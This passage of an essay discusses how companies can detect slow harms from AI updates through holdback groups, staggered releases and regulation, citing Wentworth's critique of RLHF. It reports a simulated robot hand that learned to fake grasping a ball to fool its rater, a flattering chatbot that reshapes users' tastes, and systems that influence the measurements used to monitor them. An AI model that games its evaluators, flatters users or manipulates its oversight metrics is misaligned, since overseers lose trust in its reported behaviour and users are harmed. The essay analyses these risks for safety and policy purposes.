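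Wentworth argues that RLHF trains away the AI faults that human raters notice and leaves the ones they overlook. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to hover in front of a ball so that it seemed to the rater to be grasping the ball. More time with the same raters would not have revealed the trick, and more training would have made it more convincing.

A commenter on the post objected that learning by trial and error can partly succeed. RLHF fixes some problems and hides others, so it could still make the difference between a safe system and an unsafe one. Wentworth replied that companies will fix the visible problems anyway because their customers complain about them, so safety researchers add little by working on RLHF too.

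A partial remedy for slow harms is to use some measurements, such as how often users see their friends, only for monitoring. A system that understood such a measurement well enough might still find a way to influence it. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a reply to Wentworth's argument, considers whether developers could start with an AI that is roughly under control and carefully iterate towards one that fully accepts correction, but concludes that trying to build a superintelligence this way would be reckless and probably fail.

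### When no comparison remains

We also learn little by waiting once everybody has been exposed. Wentworth's example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but slowly poisoned people. A laboratory test of the fuel could not have shown the poisoning. A useful test would have needed decades and a great many people. In effect, the whole population took part in such a test, but there was no control group.

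A holdback group prevents this if the company sets it up in time. Without one, a staggered release can be nearly as good. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared colleges that already had Facebook with colleges that did not, and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. The staggered release made this comparison possible, even though Facebook had not planned it as an experiment and the results came out more than fifteen years later.

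If a product has already reached everyone, a company can still withdraw one feature from a random group, but this has the same limits as the studies in which people quit an app. Creating a comparison group is therefore more urgent than deciding how long to observe it, because the company can extend the observation later.

### When people's tastes adapt

People may also come to like what a product has done to them. After a year with a flattering chatbot, a user may find honest friends irritating and rate the chatbot higher than before. A company that waited for late ratings would then wrongly conclude that the update had improved with time.

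The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom Wentworth quotes, makes a related point about persuasion. A campaign can learn by trial and error how to get Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't learn this way whether voting for her would help create the kind of society Bob wants, because his reactions along the way don't show that.

A change of taste isn't always a sign of harm. People learn to enjoy difficult music, and a student who hated a strict teacher may be grateful later. To tell harmful changes from harmless ones, a company can ask users before the update what they want from it, then check a year later whether they got it. It can also show conversations from the new version to people in the holdback group, whose standards the update hasn't changed. If they rate the conversations differently from users who got the update, the company at least knows that the late ratings partly reflect a change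 in the people giving them.

Time away from the product can help too. In an experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people valued Facebook less after a month without it, though their new valuation wasn't necessarily correct.

### When rivals don't wait

A cautious company may lose its users to a rival that releases everything at once. Acemoglu and Lensman's model explains why the rival would do this. A firm weighs all its profit from a new technology against only the part of the damage it would bear itself, so it adopts the technology too early. The firms that do the most damage to others may even adopt it first, if little of that damage falls on them.

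One company's caution can still protect people. Suppose it has 30% of the market, and a quarter of its users leave during a year of waiting. The remaining users, 22.5% of the market, avoid any harm the update would have done during that year. They also give the whole industry a comparison group, though an imperfect one, since people who stay with a cautious company may differ from those who leave.

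Rivals may also respond to restraint. Liski and Salanié report a two-country example, from an earlier version of their paper, in which one country's commitment to stop emitting can lead the other to stop too. This is presumably because stopping achieves more when the other country isn't about to trigger the catastrophe anyway. AI companies may be in a similar position, though customers can switch between companies much faster than between countries. A delay like Anthropic's is more likely to influence competitors if they can verify it.

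Governments can remove some of the pressure. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the ideal remedy is a tax on each sector equal to the expected damage that its firms would not bear. A single tax for all sectors can delay adoption, but it can't stop the most dangerous sectors from adopting first. Regulators can prevent this by barring high-damage sectors from using the technology until the risk is lower. Guerreiro and colleagues add that taxes can't fully solve the problem when developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what each developer believes, so they prefer testing.

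Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* discusses what scholars call the *pacing problem*, in which technology develops too quickly for laws and regulations to keep up. A rule against a particular slow harm can't be written until somebody has found the harm. A rule that requires every large company to keep a comparison group for a year can be written earlier, and it would impose the same delay on rivals.
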